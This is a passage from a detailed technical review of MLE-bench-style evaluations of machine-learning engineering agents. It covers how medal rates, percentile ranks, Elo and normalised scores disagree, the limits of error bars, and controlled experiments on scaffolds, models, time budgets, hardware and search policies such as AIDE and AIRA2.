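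Elo and HumanRank sometimes put models in different orders. On image contests, OpenAI's o3-mini had a higher Elo rating than Gemini 2.5 Pro (1207 against 1177) but a lower HumanRank (35.0 per cent against 42.8). On language contests, DeepSeek-R1 was 200 Elo points ahead of GPT-4o, which implies that it should win about three matches in four, yet GPT-4o had a slightly higher average HumanRank.

This can happen because Elo doesn't account for margins of victory. A model that beats another by 2 percentile points in eight contests and loses to it by 10 points in two gets the higher Elo rating but the lower average percentile.

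The Elo matches are only between models, so a rating of 1,200 doesn't show where a model would place on a human leaderboard. The rating also depends on which other models took part. MLE-Dojo's public leaderboard ranks models by Elo alone, which is reasonable for choosing between models but omits the human comparison that makes old Kaggle contests attractive.

### One submission under every measure

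In a hypothetical contest, 500 teams are scored by accuracy. The example entry scores 0.500, the median team 0.880, the lowest-ranked bronze medallist 0.900, the lowest-ranked gold medallist 0.910 and the winner 0.920. An agent scores 0.898 and comes 126th.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Medal | none, because bronze stops at 100th |
| Above median | yes |
| Percentile rank | 74.9 |
| HumanRank, if both leaderboards agree | 74.8% |
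| Normalised score, winner as reference | 0.948 |
| Normalised score, gold threshold as reference | 0.971 |
| Elo | a win over an agent on 0.897, a loss to an agent on 0.899 |

This submission counts the same as a crashed program in a medal rate. Its normalised score is 0.948, close to the winner's, with the example entry as the baseline and the winner as the reference. If the researcher uses the median team as the baseline instead, the score drops to 0.45.

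Suppose the agent improves its accuracy to 0.900 and reaches 100th place. Its normalised score against the winner rises from 0.948 to 0.952, its percentile rank from 74.9 to 80.2, and its medal score from zero to the maximum. The normalised score is probably the best guide for someone who wants to use the predictions, since it doesn't matter to them how many teams scored 0.899. The medal is the better measure of whether the agent can keep up with skilled specialists.

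### Where the measures disagree on real results

*MLE-World* (Ko, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) examines how much the choice of measure matters in practice. The paper is mainly about a model that predicts a program's output without running it, so that an agent can screen more ideas. An appendix breaks down 306 submissions from plain AIDE and five versions of it that use these predictions. Each of the six agents ran three times on each of 17 contests from MLE-bench Lite.

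No agent won gold in 12 of the 17 contests, and no agent won any medal in nine of them. Medal rates therefore can't distinguish the agents in those nine contests, even though the agents' percentile ranks often differed. In the English text normalisation contest, where competitors convert written text into the words a person would speak, the six agents' mean percentiles ranged from 2.9 to 53.9, but they won only one medal between them.

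The golds are missing partly because of the agents, not only because of the contests. Ko and colleagues used a fairly small model, Qwen3.5-9B, to write the code. Du and colleagues used Google's much stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro and report a gold rate of 54.5 per cent on MLE-bench Lite, equivalent to 12 of its 22 contests. As agents improve, medal rates therefore become more informative on the harder contests and less so on the easy ones, which every agent wins.

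One contest in the appendix had already reached that point. Detecting Insults in Social Commentary has 50 teams on its leaderboard, so the top five places earn gold, and 17 of the 18 submissions earned it. The contest accounted for more than half of the experiment's 31 golds but barely helped to distinguish the agents.

A contest on spotting cacti in aerial photographs has the opposite problem. Of its 1,221 teams, 150 share a perfect score of 1.0, meaning their models rated every photo with a cactus above every photo without one. Any lower score ranks 151st at best, and the last bronze medal goes to 122nd place, so gold, silver and bronze all require a perfect score. An agent that scored 0.99996 therefore received no medal.

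Percentile rank also works poorly for this contest. The near-perfect entry beats 87.7 per cent of the field, and so does a perfect entry, because it only ties with the other 150 perfect entries. If a researcher instead puts everyone with a perfect score in first place and uses the formula from Hambardzumyan and colleagues, the perfect entry gets 100. Researchers who report percentile ranks need to explain how they treat ties, since the choice changes a perfect entry's result here by about 12 points.

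The ranking of whole agents also depended on the measure. "Fusion", one of the five versions that use predictions, merges several candidate programs into a new one.

| Result in 51 attempts | Plain AIDE | Fusion |
|---|---|---|
| Gold medals | 6 | 3 |
| Medals of any kind | 11 | 11 |
| Valid submissions | 40 | 49 |
| Mean percentile rank | 36.9 | 47.2 |

Plain AIDE won more golds than Fusion, the two tied on total medals, and Fusion's average percentile rank was ten points higher. Most of that percentile gap arises because Ko and colleagues score an invalid submission as zero. Among valid submissions, the average percentile ranks were 47.0 for AIDE and 49.1 for Fusion. Fusion was much better at producing valid submissions and perhaps slightly better at machine learning. AIDE's lead in golds is only three, so it may well be luck.

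Ko and colleagues conclude that percentile rank should be the main measure. Their reasons are good, but the choice also favours their method. In this experiment, all five versions that use predictions beat plain AIDE on mean percentile, but on medals one did better, three tied and one did worse.

Given the listed team counts and Kaggle's medal rules, a human entry picked at random from each of the 17 leaderboards would win a medal about 20 per cent of the time and have an average percentile of 50. Plain AIDE won medals at a similar rate, in 22 per cent of attempts, but did considerably worse overall, with an average percentile of 37.

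Ko and colleagues recognise that percentile rank has its own weakness where many teams have similar scores. On English text normalisation, an accuracy of 0.964 is at the 6th percentile and 0.990 is at the 47th, so a gain of 0.026 moves an agent past two-fifths of the field. But that gain cuts the error rate from 3.6 per cent to 1.0 per cent, removing nearly three-quarters of the mistakes, so here the percentile gives a better idea of the improvement than the raw accuracy does.

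The ranking of stronger agents can also depend on the measure. Du and colleagues compiled a table of published results on all 75 contests. On medal rate, the headline measure, the agent AIBuildAI is slightly ahead of another agent, MARS+, by 63.1 per cent to 62.7. But MARS+ has a higher rate of gold medals (33.8 per cent to 25.8) and of above-median scores (74.2 per cent to 71.1).

### What the error bars cover

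Each contest in the full benchmark counts for $100/75 = 1.33$ percentage points of the medal rate. With three runs per contest, a medal in one run adds 0.44 points. On MLE-bench Lite, each contest counts for 4.5 points and a medal in one run adds 1.5.

Du and colleagues report a medal rate of 65.3 per cent for their agent, MLEvolve, 2.2 points ahead of AIBuildAI. With three runs at each of 75 contests, that is a lead of five medals in 225 attempts. The reported errors are ±0.8 for MLEvolve and ±0.4 for AIBuildAI, so the lead looks reliable.

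These error bars show how much the total varies when the same agent repeats the same contests. Chan and colleagues calculate theirs the same way, as one standard error over repeated runs. MLEvolve's gold rate appears as 34.7 ± 0.0 because it won 26 golds in each of its three runs. The bars don't measure how much the total would vary with a different selection of contests.

That luck matters as soon as anyone wants to generalise beyond the 75. Suppose that they are a random sample from a larger pool of similar contests, and that an agent always wins a medal in a fraction $p$ of the pool and never wins one in the rest. The standard error from the choice of contests is then

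$$100 \times \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

where $n$ is the number of contests in the sample. For $p = 0.653$ and $n = 75$ it is 5.5 points, about seven times the published error. For the same medal rate on the 22 contests in Lite it is 10 points. The error is somewhat smaller if the agent wins some contests only part of the time. In practice, though, the 75 aren't a random sample, because OpenAI selected them by the criteria that the benchmark needed.

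A comparison between two agents is usually more reliable than either agent's own score, because both attempt the same contests and an easy selection raises both scores. Ko and colleagues account for this with a paired task bootstrap. They repeatedly draw 17 contests from their original 17, allowing repeats, then recalculate the gap between two agents each time and see how much it varies.

In the main experiment, which used 12-hour runs, the best version had a mean percentile of 52.1, with an error of 0.8 across repeated runs. It beat plain AIDE by 6.7 points, with a bootstrap error of 2.5. The other four versions beat plain AIDE by between 1.7 and 5.9 points, but each lead was less than twice its error. The evidence that the method helps is therefore reasonable for the best version and weak for the rest.

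Even this bootstrap resamples only the contests that the researchers included. Ko and colleagues left out five of the 22 in Lite, mostly because their agents rarely produced working programs for them, so resampling cannot show how the comparison would have turned out on those five.

### Who is on the leaderboard

Anyone can enter a Kaggle competition, and the leaderboard keeps casual and abandoned entries, such as that of someone who uploaded the example file on the first day and never came back. These entries mostly sit near the bottom, where they raise an agent's percentile rank and lower the median that it has to beat, so the median entry doesn't represent the work of a median data scientist.

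Suppose 1,000 teams compete seriously and an agent's score would place it 150th. Its percentile rank is 85.1, and it misses bronze, which stops at 100th place. If 1,000 casual entrants join and all finish below the serious teams, the agent is still 150th, but its percentile rank rises to 92.5. Bronze now extends to 200th place, so the agent wins one. The median score falls to about that of the weakest serious team.

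In contests with 250 to 999 teams, casual entries can't create extra bronze or silver medals because the number of places is fixed, but they still affect percentile ranks. If a field grows from 300 to 900 teams through weak entries alone, the percentile rank of the team in 101st place rises from 67 to 89, but the team still wins no medal. A normalised score with the winner as reference doesn't change, which is one of the best arguments for using it.

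Teams mostly lower an agent's percentile rank compared with what it would be if the same people had competed alone. A single leaderboard entry may be the work of several people who shared ideas and combined their models, which usually improves the score. Merging can also help the agent slightly, because three competitors who were already ahead of it take up only one place above it once they form a team.

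When many teams submit the same public notebook, a small difference in score can become a large difference in percentile rank. If 200 of 1,000 teams submit a notebook unchanged, an agent that scores slightly above it ranks 20 percentile points higher than one that scores slightly below. The 200 entries are all one person's solution, so beating all of them takes no more skill than beating one.

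## Controlled experiments on models, attempts, time and hardware

Agents with different medal rates usually differ in several ways, such as the model, the scaffold, the time limit and the number of GPUs. When Chan and colleagues introduced MLE-bench in October 2024, they ran experiments that changed one of these at a time. Agents had the usual 24 hours and a single A10 GPU for each of the 75 contests, except in the experiments that varied time or hardware. The researchers ran o1-preview in AIDE 16 times per contest, GPT-4o in AIDE 36 times and most other agents three times. These agents are long out of date, but the experiments still show which conditions can change a medal rate and roughly by how much.

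### Scaffolds and models

To compare scaffolds, Chan and colleagues kept GPT-4o as the model and changed the program around it. MLAB is the step-by-step loop from MLAgentBench, and OpenHands is an open-source scaffold for general software work. Both give the model a set of tools and let it choose what to do. AIDE keeps a tree of candidate programs and repeatedly prompts the model to fix or improve one of them. In a second comparison, they kept AIDE and changed the model.

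| Scaffold and model | Valid file (%) | Above median (%) | Any medal (%) | Medals per 100 valid files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE, o1-preview | 82.8 | 29.4 | 16.9 ± 1.1 | 20 |
| AIDE, GPT-4o | 54.9 | 14.4 | 8.7 ± 0.5 | 16 |
| AIDE, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 51.1 | 12.9 | 7.6 ± 1.8 | 15 |
| AIDE, Llama 3.1 405B | 27.3 | 6.7 | 3.0 ± 1.0 | 11 |
| OpenHands, GPT-4o | 52.0 | 7.1 | 4.4 ± 1.4 | 8 |
| MLAB, GPT-4o | 44.3 | 1.9 | 0.8 ± 0.5 | 2 |

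The last column divides the medal rate by the rate of valid files. With GPT-4o, the three scaffolds produced valid files about equally often, so AIDE's lead comes mostly from better predictions. By contrast, o1-preview won 1.9 times as many medals as GPT-4o and produced 1.5 times as many valid files, so more than half of its advantage may come from producing valid files more often. This split is rough, since the extra valid files may have come from harder contests. The results for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet are too close to rank the two models.

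The gaps between models also depended on the type of contest, which the averages don't show. On tabular contests, all four models in AIDE won medals in 17.5 to 20.0 per cent of attempts, and GPT-4o did just as well in OpenHands. The gaps were larger in image classification, where o1-preview won medals in 17.9 per cent of attempts and GPT-4o in 8.7 per cent, and in text classification, where the figures were 11.7 and 1.2 per cent. GPT-4o did better at text classification in OpenHands, at 8.6 per cent, though with an error of 4.8 points.

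Neither the scaffold comparison nor the model comparison fully isolated the variable being tested. Chan and colleagues had modified some scaffolds more than others. They rewrote AIDE's prompts to stress the need for a valid file, and they reworded MLAB's tools to discourage it from finishing early. They didn't change OpenHands's tools, but they ran it with 100 GB of the machine's 440 GB of memory. In the model comparison, GPT-4o handled AIDE's feedback step whichever model wrote the code. Chan and colleagues expect this made little difference, because the step is mainly about formatting.

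OpenAI's online leaderboard has slightly different figures for the same agents, including 17.1 per cent for o1-preview and 1.6 per cent for MLAB.

### How the 2024 agents failed

In AIDE, GPT-4o left no submission file in 29 per cent of runs and an invalid one in another 16 per cent. The o1-preview agent almost always left a file, but the file was also invalid in about 16 per cent of runs. The instructions encouraged agents to use the format checker, but the transcripts show that they didn't always do so.

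MLAB and OpenHands tended to stop early, sometimes within the first few minutes, despite instructions to keep improving for the full 24 hours. AIDE's loop keeps prompting the model until time runs out or it has generated 500 candidate programs. Some of AIDE's lead may therefore come simply from working longer.

MLAB also tended to open files thousands of lines long, which filled the model's context window (the amount of text it can take in at once). Agents on all three scaffolds ran commands that overloaded the machine's disk or memory, which killed the process and ended the run. They rarely mentioned how long their code would take to run.

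A model can know a great deal about machine learning and still lose a day's work to a full disk. In a conference talk about the benchmark, Chan and colleagues called the scaffolds immature and warned that it is easy to underestimate a model's ability. The 2024 medal rates reflect what these models achieved with the scaffolds of the time, which is probably less than they could have achieved. Invalid files have since become rare. In *Pro² Agent*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) report that an agent built at Google and Johns Hopkins University produced valid files for all 75 contests.

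### Several attempts at each contest

An agent that fails once may succeed on another try. The measure pass@k estimates how often at least one of $k$ attempts would win a medal. If an agent has made $n$ runs at a contest and $c$ of them won medals, then for that contest

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the chance that $k$ runs, drawn at random from the $n$, all failed. The benchmark's score is the average over contests.

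Suppose an agent makes four runs at each of three contests and wins a medal in all four runs at the first, one at the second and none at the third. With $k = 1$, the contests score 1, 0.25 and 0, an average of 42 per cent. With $k = 2$, three of the six possible pairs of runs at the second contest include the successful one, so its score rises to 0.5 and the average to 50 per cent. The other two scores stay the same, because extra attempts help only at contests where the agent succeeds in some runs but not all.

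o1-preview's medal rate rose from 16.9 per cent with one attempt to 34.1 per cent with eight. GPT-4o needed six attempts to reach 17.0 per cent, about the same rate as o1-preview with one.

If o1-preview had the same 16.9 per cent chance of a medal in every competition, eight independent attempts would have won at least one medal in 77 per cent of competitions ($1 - 0.831^8$). The real figure is less than half that because its successes were concentrated in certain competitions. In about two-thirds of the benchmark's competitions, eight attempts would typically win no medal.

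Achieving the pass@k rate also requires knowing which attempt won. The researchers know because they have the test answers, but a user without them has only validation scores for choosing among the eight submissions, and the best score may result from overfitting or a careless split of the training data. Choosing at random would win a medal 16.9 per cent of the time, and choosing perfectly would win one 34.1 per cent of the time. Choosing by validation score would probably give a rate between the two, but the experiment doesn't show where.

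Chan and colleagues defend pass@k by arguing that people can run many attempts and keep the best when a task has an automatic metric. This is right for a task such as making code run faster, since anyone can time the result. It is partly right for Kaggle competitors, who see public scores, but not for an MLE-bench agent, which gets no scores. Users can also average the predictions from several attempts, which pass@k doesn't account for. The averaged predictions can score higher than any of the attempts, so pass@8 isn't a strict upper limit on what eight runs could achieve.

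Repeated attempts matter less for an agent that is already consistent. In *ScienceFlow* (2026), a Huawei team ran such an agent three times on all 75 contests. The agent won medals in 54, 53 and 51 contests, an average of 70.2 per cent. Counting a medal in any of the three runs as a success raises the rate only to 72.0 per cent.

### A longer run

Chan and colleagues also gave GPT-4o in AIDE 100 hours per contest instead of 24 and raised the limit on candidate programs from 500 to 5,000. Every hour they saved and graded the program that AIDE rated best at that point. The medal rate was 11.8 per cent after 100 hours, against 8.7 per cent in the standard experiment, a difference of a little over two contests out of 75.

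Many of the medals came in the first couple of hours, and the rest accumulated slowly. Chan and colleagues said in their talk that progress continued past 80 hours. The count sometimes fell from one hour to the next because AIDE replaced a medal-winning program with one it wrongly judged better. This failure to recognise a winning program is the pass@k problem within a single run.

The experiments don't settle whether restarting is a better use of the time than continuing. Six separate attempts take 144 hours and reach 17.0 per cent, but that figure assumes a perfect choice among the six, while the 11.8 per cent depends on AIDE's own choice.

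### More and less hardware

GPT-4o in AIDE won medals in 9.1 ± 1.0 per cent of attempts with no GPU, 8.7 ± 0.5 per cent with one and 10.2 ± 2.0 per cent with two. Chance could explain all of these differences.

Chan and colleagues read several logs from the runs with a second GPU and found no attempt to use it, which explains why it made little difference. It is harder to explain why removing the only GPU did no damage, and they call the overall result surprising. GPUs matter most for training large neural networks on images and text, and GPT-4o seldom won medals in image or text classification. Its successes probably came mostly from models small enough to train on 36 ordinary processors within a day. Nearly half of its runs also ended without a valid file, and such a run fails whatever hardware it uses.

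The experiment shows that GPT-4o in AIDE didn't make effective use of better hardware, but this may not hold for other agents. Newer agents that run several experiments at once, such as Meta's AIRA2, have an obvious use for more GPUs.

*ScienceFlow* estimates that limiting an agent of this newer kind to one GPU per contest, instead of up to two, would lower its medal rate from 70.2 to 63.6 per cent. The team didn't rerun the agent with one GPU. They worked from existing records and removed all six medal-winning contests that used two GPUs, which left 48 medals in the best run. Some of those six might have won a medal on one GPU with a smaller model, so the true loss could be much less than 6.7 points. In the contests with detailed records, the agent's GPUs ran at an average of only 27.5 per cent of capacity.

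### Time budgets in 2026

Several 2026 results show one system at two points in time:

| Agent | Shorter time | Longer time | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| PiEvolve | 52.0% at 12 hours | 61.3% at 24 hours | three runs, with missing ones counted as failures |
| Pro² Agent | 70.7% at 24 hours | 76.0% at 48 hours | one run at each budget |
| ScienceFlow | 46.7% at 4 hours | 72.0% at 24 hours | best of three runs, from the same records |

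PiEvolve comes from Fractal AI Research and mainly uses Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview. On OpenAI's leaderboard, doubling its time budget raised its medals by 18 per cent, or seven more contests per run, five of them of medium complexity. GPT-4o's gain in 2024 was about 16 per cent per doubling, from a far lower base.

The PiEvolve gap is hard to interpret because the leaderboard doesn't show how many runs were missing at each budget, and missing runs could explain some of the difference. It also doesn't show whether the 12-hour figure comes from separate runs or from the 24-hour runs at their halfway point.

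With the extra day, Pro² Agent won 57 medals instead of 53. The share of contests in which it beat the median team stayed at 84.0 per cent, so the extra time seems to have turned above-median results into medals without improving below-median results enough to pass the median. Chen and colleagues take the increase as a sign that their agent keeps winning more medals as it gets more time, but the evidence is thin because there was only one run at each budget. If Pro² Agent varies from run to run as much as ScienceFlow does, the difference between two runs with the same budget would have a standard deviation of about two medals. A difference of four is suggestive, but it could be due to chance.

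The ScienceFlow figure of 35 contests within four hours needs the most care because the agent never did a four-hour run. The Huawei team describes the figure as the best result observed in the task logs. An agent that knew it had four hours might have trained smaller models and finished more of them. The figure should be compared with the 54 contests in which any of the three runs had won a medal by the end, so the table uses 72.0 per cent instead of the usual 70.2.

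The times for individual contests in *ScienceFlow* are more informative than the total. In OpenVaccine, the agent won its first medal after an average of 0.07 hours, or about four minutes. Human teams had almost four weeks, so this speed is further reason to suspect that the rebuilt test set is too easy. In four image contests, including one on telling icebergs from ships in satellite radar images, the first medal took more than 22 hours on average. With a 12-hour limit, the agent would probably have missed these medals, and with a 48-hour limit it might have won others like them.

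### What a controlled comparison can isolate

Comparing two versions of an agent on the same contests cancels out faults that affect both, such as an easy test set. Chen and colleagues did this on MLE-bench Lite by removing their agent's running list of suspected problems and possible remedies while keeping the models, tools and time limit the same. The medal rate over three runs fell from 89.4 to 56.1 per cent, a loss of about seven contests out of 22, which is far too large to put down to chance. A fault that helps only one version doesn't cancel out, as when only one agent finds leaked answers.

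Comparisons between published systems lack such controls. PiEvolve reached 61.3 per cent in 24 hours, and Du and colleagues' MLEvolve reached the same score in 12, both using mainly Gemini 3 Pro Preview. These results don't establish that MLEvolve's scaffold is twice as fast, because PiEvolve also used GPT-5 for some of its parts and OpenAI's leaderboard has no column for hardware. Chen and colleagues describe their table of rival systems as context, not as a controlled comparison.

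Even a well-controlled result may hold only for the combination tested. Chan and colleagues tested six of the 12 possible combinations of four models and three scaffolds. Their results don't show whether o1-preview would also have doubled GPT-4o's medal rate in OpenHands, where the model decides when to stop.

Changing the model is the least specific intervention. *ScienceFlow* compares four models in the same scaffold on one of Kaggle's monthly practice contests, with three runs each. The best, GLM-5.1, scored 0.9947 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Preview scored 0.9882 for about a sixtieth of the cost. The models differ in how well they reason, how reliably they write code and how much work they complete in 24 hours. They may also differ in how much material about old Kaggle contests their training data included, and comparing medal rates cannot separate that knowledge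 from skill.

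## Controlled experiments on agents that search over programs

Kaggle competitors mostly work by trial and error. They write a rough program, score it on held-out data, change something and score it again. AIDE, the scaffold behind the best MLE-bench results of 2024, automates this loop, and many later agents are variations on it. Researchers have varied how the agent writes programs, how it chooses which one to work on next and how it measures how good a program is. They have found that the way an agent measures programs matters at least as much as the way it searches for them.

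### How AIDE works

Jiang, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *AIDE*, treat a contest as an optimisation problem. If $S$ is the set of possible programs and $h(s)$ is the validation score of program $s$, the agent is looking for

$$s^* = \arg\max_{s \in S} h(s).$$

AIDE keeps its programs in a tree. Each node is a complete program that trains a model, scores it on held-back training data and writes a submission file. Three operators, each with its own prompt to the language model, create new nodes:

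- Draft plans and writes a program from scratch.
- Debug rewrites a program that crashed, using its error message.
- Improve makes a single change to a working program, so that any change in the score has one likely cause.

AIDE follows a fixed rule to decide whether to draft, debug or improve a program. It first drafts a set number of initial programs. It then debugs any crashed program that it hasn't already tried to fix too many times, and otherwise improves the working program with the best validation score. When time runs out, it submits the program with the best validation score.

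In an invented contest on classifying short texts, with AIDE set to make three drafts, the tree might grow like this:

| Node | Operator | Parent | Program | Validation accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Draft | none | logistic regression on word counts | 0.810 |
| 2 | Draft | none | boosted decision trees | crashed |
| 3 | Draft | none | small pretrained language model | 0.780 |
| 4 | Debug | 2 | the same trees, with a wrong column name fixed | 0.840 |
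| 5 | Improve | 4 | adds counts of letter sequences | 0.860 |
| 6 | Improve | 5 | uses shallower trees | 0.855 |
| 7 | Improve | 5 | averages five copies of the model | 0.865 |

Node 6 did worse than its parent, so AIDE went back to node 5 for the next attempt. If time runs out here, it submits node 7. It never returned to node 3, the pretrained language model, which might have won after two or three changes, because AIDE only improves whichever program is currently ahead. Jiang and colleagues suspect this greedy rule is why human experts eventually overtook AIDE on a set of AI research tasks after it had led for the first few hours.

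Each prompt to the language model contains the program to be changed, a short description of the data, and a summary of earlier attempts with their scores instead of the full history. The summary keeps the prompt from filling the model's context window as attempts accumulate.

AIDE made a large difference to the models of its time. Jiang and colleagues report that o1-preview won medals in 7.6 per cent of attempts on MLE-bench Lite without AIDE and 36.4 per cent with it. The share of attempts that produced a valid file rose from 63.6 to 92.4 per cent, but that explains only part of the gain, because the share of valid files that won medals also rose, from 12 to 39 per cent. The experiment changed the whole scaffold at once, so it doesn't separate the effects of the tree, the debugging prompts and working until the time is up.

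Weco AI's own early test of AIDE also included H2O AutoML, an older kind of tool that tries combinations from a fixed set of model types. On 16 tabular contests, H2O beat 35 per cent of human entries on average, a person instructing ChatGPT beat 41 per cent, and AIDE with GPT-4 Turbo beat 51 per cent. AIDE's lead over H2O is probably due in part to writing code, which lets an agent try methods outside a fixed set, but H2O also had only ten minutes to search.

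### Operators and search policies

*AI Research Agents for Machine Learning* (Toledo, Hambardzumyan et al., 2025) tested whether a cleverer search rule than AIDE's would find better programs. Its framework, AIRA-dojo, divides an agent into operators, which turn existing programs into new ones, and a search policy, which decides what to work on next, so researchers can change one while keeping the other fixed.

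They compared greedy search, which is AIDE's approach, with Monte Carlo tree search and evolutionary search. Monte Carlo tree search gives some of its attempts to branches that look worse but that it has hardly explored. In its standard form it picks the branch with the highest value of

$$U_i = \bar{v}_i + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n_i}}$$

where $\bar{v}_i$ is the average score in branch $i$, $n_i$ is the number of visits to that branch, $N$ is the number of visits to its parent, and $c$ controls how much the agent explores. AIRA-dojo first puts the scores on a common scale, according to *FML-bench* (2026). Suppose the decision-tree branch in the example averages 0.9 on the new scale after nine visits, and the language-model branch averages 0.6 after one. With $c = 0.5$, their values are 1.15 and 1.36, so the agent goes back to the language model that AIDE abandoned.

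Evolutionary search keeps a population of programs and picks parents from it partly at random, favouring the better ones. It then changes one parent or combines two. In the example, it could average the predictions of the decision trees and the language model. AIDE's Improve operator is unlikely to do this because it starts from one program.

The operators in AIRA-dojo resemble AIDE's. *DrugSAGE* (2026), which applied the framework to drug discovery, lists them as draft, improve, debug and analyse. The draft prompt calls for a simple program in some rounds and a more complex one in others. This probably helps because a model given the same prompt repeatedly tends to produce similar programs, which leaves the search policy with few distinct options.

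The best pairing of operators and policy raised the medal rate on MLE-bench Lite from 39.6 to 47.7 per cent, a gain of just under two contests out of 22. Toledo and colleagues attribute the gain to how operators and policy work together. With AIDE's original operators, more advanced policies brought only marginal benefits, according to *ScienceFlow*. Hambardzumyan and colleagues, many of whom also worked on AIRA-dojo, say that the improvement over greedy search was not statistically significant. They add that noisy validation scores may have hidden a real difference, since even a good policy will choose badly if it relies on bad scores.

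A team at EPFL and Apple repeated the comparison with newer models in *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*. A coding agent wrote each program, and the policies had 24 hours on each of 29 contests. One policy always continued from the latest program, another continued from the best, a third used a formula that rewards exploration, and a fourth started every attempt from scratch. The largest gap between any two was 2.7 percentile points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −1.4 to 6.6, so chance could explain it.

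Changing the model can matter more than changing the search policy. *MARS* (2026) ran AIRA-dojo with two Google models in the same environment, without changing the search. Gemini 2.5 Pro won medals in 20.0 per cent of attempts and Gemini 3 Pro Preview in 31.1 per cent, though the second figure has a standard error of 4.4 points.

### Why the best validation score misleads

An agent that tries many programs and keeps the one with the highest validation score will tend to keep a lucky one. Suppose it writes 20 programs that are all 85 per cent accurate on new data, and each program scores itself on its own random set of 1,000 held-back examples. The scores vary around 0.850 with a standard error of

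$$\sqrt{\frac{0.85 \times 0.15}{1000}} \approx 0.011.$$

The best of the 20 scores will be about 0.871 on average, or about 0.878 with 100 programs. The agent's record therefore shows steady progress even though nothing has improved.

The noise can also make the agent discard its best program. If one of the 20 programs is really 86 per cent accurate and the other 19 are 85 per cent accurate, the better one gets the top validation score only about 20 per cent of the time. With 99 others instead of 19, the chance falls to about 7 per cent. A longer search normally finds more good programs too, so it may still be worthwhile, but some of the benefit is lost when the agent picks the wrong one at the end.

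In the example tree, nodes 5, 6 and 7 might score 0.852, 0.858 and 0.849 on the hidden test data. AIDE would submit node 7, which scores almost a percentage point lower than node 6, a solution it had already written and discarded.

Toledo and colleagues measured how many medals their agents would have won if they had always submitted the program with the best test score. Hambardzumyan and colleagues put the difference from the actual medal rate at 9 to 13 percentage points, at least as large as the gain from redesigning the operators and search policy. No real agent could close the whole gap, because the best test score is partly due to luck on the test data.

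Sampling noise is only one cause of misleading validation scores. In AIDE and AIRA-dojo, each program computes its own score, so a bug can produce a perfect score for a worthless model. A greedy agent will then spend the rest of its run trying to improve that program. The scaffold may also misread the score in the program's output, and programs that split the data differently get easier or harder validation sets.

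### Hidden and consistent evaluation

Hambardzumyan and colleagues tried to fix this in AIRA2 by taking the scoring away from the agent. Before the search begins, they split the labelled data once into three parts: 80 per cent for training, 10 per cent for guiding the search and 10 per cent for choosing the final submission. The agent sees labels only for the training part. A separate process runs and scores each program the agent finishes, and returns a single number. The agent never sees the score used to choose the final submission.

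Using the same split for every program makes comparisons much more reliable. Suppose one program is 86 per cent accurate, another is 85 per cent accurate, and exactly one of them is right on 5 per cent of examples. If each is scored on its own 1,000 examples, the better program scores higher about 74 per cent of the time. If both are scored on the same 1,000 examples, this rises to about 92 per cent, because a hard example lowers both scores.

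When the team removed the hidden evaluation and let AIRA2's agents score themselves again, the system's average percentile rank on MLE-bench-30 was 56.8 instead of 71.8 at 24 hours, and 56.3 instead of 76.0 at 72 hours. (These figures come from the paper's results table; its text gives smaller losses of 13.0 and 18.4 points.) Without the hidden evaluation, the average rank was no higher at 72 hours than at 24.

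Earlier researchers had seen similar stagnation and blamed overfitting to the validation data. Hambardzumyan and colleagues tested this explanation by choosing the final program either by its score on the data that guided the search or by its score on the untouched data. If the search had overfitted, choosing by the untouched data should have produced much better programs. The choice of method made almost no difference, and test results kept improving under both. The earlier stagnation therefore seems to have come mostly from inconsistent scoring, at least over searches of this length.

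The experiment removed the fixed split, the hidden labels and the external scoring together, so it doesn't show which of them helped most. It also required people to prepare extra splits for every contest, which a Kaggle competitor does alone. To get cleaner scores, AIRA2 set aside a fifth of its training data and never put it back before submitting.

An agent can get some of the same consistency without outside help. In the EPFL and Apple experiments, agents that made every attempt from scratch finished 6.8 percentile points below what their best program would have earned. A single agent that worked continuously for 24 hours lost only 1.9 points. The team suggests that this agent did better because it kept reusing one validation procedure.

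### GPUs, sub-agents and evolution

AIRA2 normally runs eight sub-agents, each with its own GPU. A sub-agent can inspect the data, run small experiments and fix errors over many steps before it submits a program, whereas an AIDE operator gets one reply from the model each time it runs. A central program uses an evolutionary algorithm to choose the parent programs. If $N$ programs are ranked from 1 (best) to $N$, the probability of choosing the program with rank $r$ is proportional to $(N-r+1)^{1/T}$. Hambardzumyan and colleagues set $T$ to 0.2, which strongly favours the top-ranked programs. With ten programs, the best is chosen 45 per cent of the time and the fifth-best 3.5 per cent.

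They then removed parts of the system one at a time. These are the average percentile ranks on MLE-bench-30 with Gemini 3 Pro Preview:

| Version of AIRA2 | 3 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system, 8 GPUs | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |
| 4 GPUs | 56.9 | 71.2 | 76.5 |
| 1 GPU | 41.3 | 56.8 | 63.5 |
| Single replies instead of sub-agents | 54.4 | 68.6 | 73.7 |
| No evolution | 54.7 | 64.0 | 65.2 |
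| No hidden evaluation | 43.4 | 56.8 | 56.3 |

The standard errors are between 3.4 and 4.3 points. Going from one GPU to four made a large difference, but going from four to eight made almost none after the first day. Sub-agents helped most at three hours, and their lead shrank to 2.3 points by 72 hours, which is well within the error. Hambardzumyan and colleagues interpret this as a gain in speed, because the simpler version can also fix its mistakes through repeated single replies if it has enough time.

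The version without evolution shows what the search adds to computing power. It used all eight GPUs, but each sub-agent started over after every submission and learned nothing from the others. Its score rose quickly, then levelled off at about what a single GPU with evolution eventually reached. The full system was 7.8 points ahead after one day and 10.8 after three. The experiment doesn't compare evolution with another way of sharing earlier programs, so the benefit may come from building on those programs rather than from evolution in particular.

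Hambardzumyan and colleagues also fitted a formula for the percentile rank $P$ after $t$ hours with $N$ sub-agents:

$$P = 100 \times \frac{g}{1+g}, \qquad g = 0.973 \times \log_{10}(2.631t+1) \times \log_{10}(4.854N+1)$$

For a budget of 24 GPU-hours, the formula gives 57 for one sub-agent working for 24 hours, 61 for four sub-agents working for six hours each, and 60 for eight working for three hours each. It fits the measured averages closely, but it assumes that an agent with enough time or hardware would eventually beat every human entry, which three days of data can't establish.

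### What later systems add

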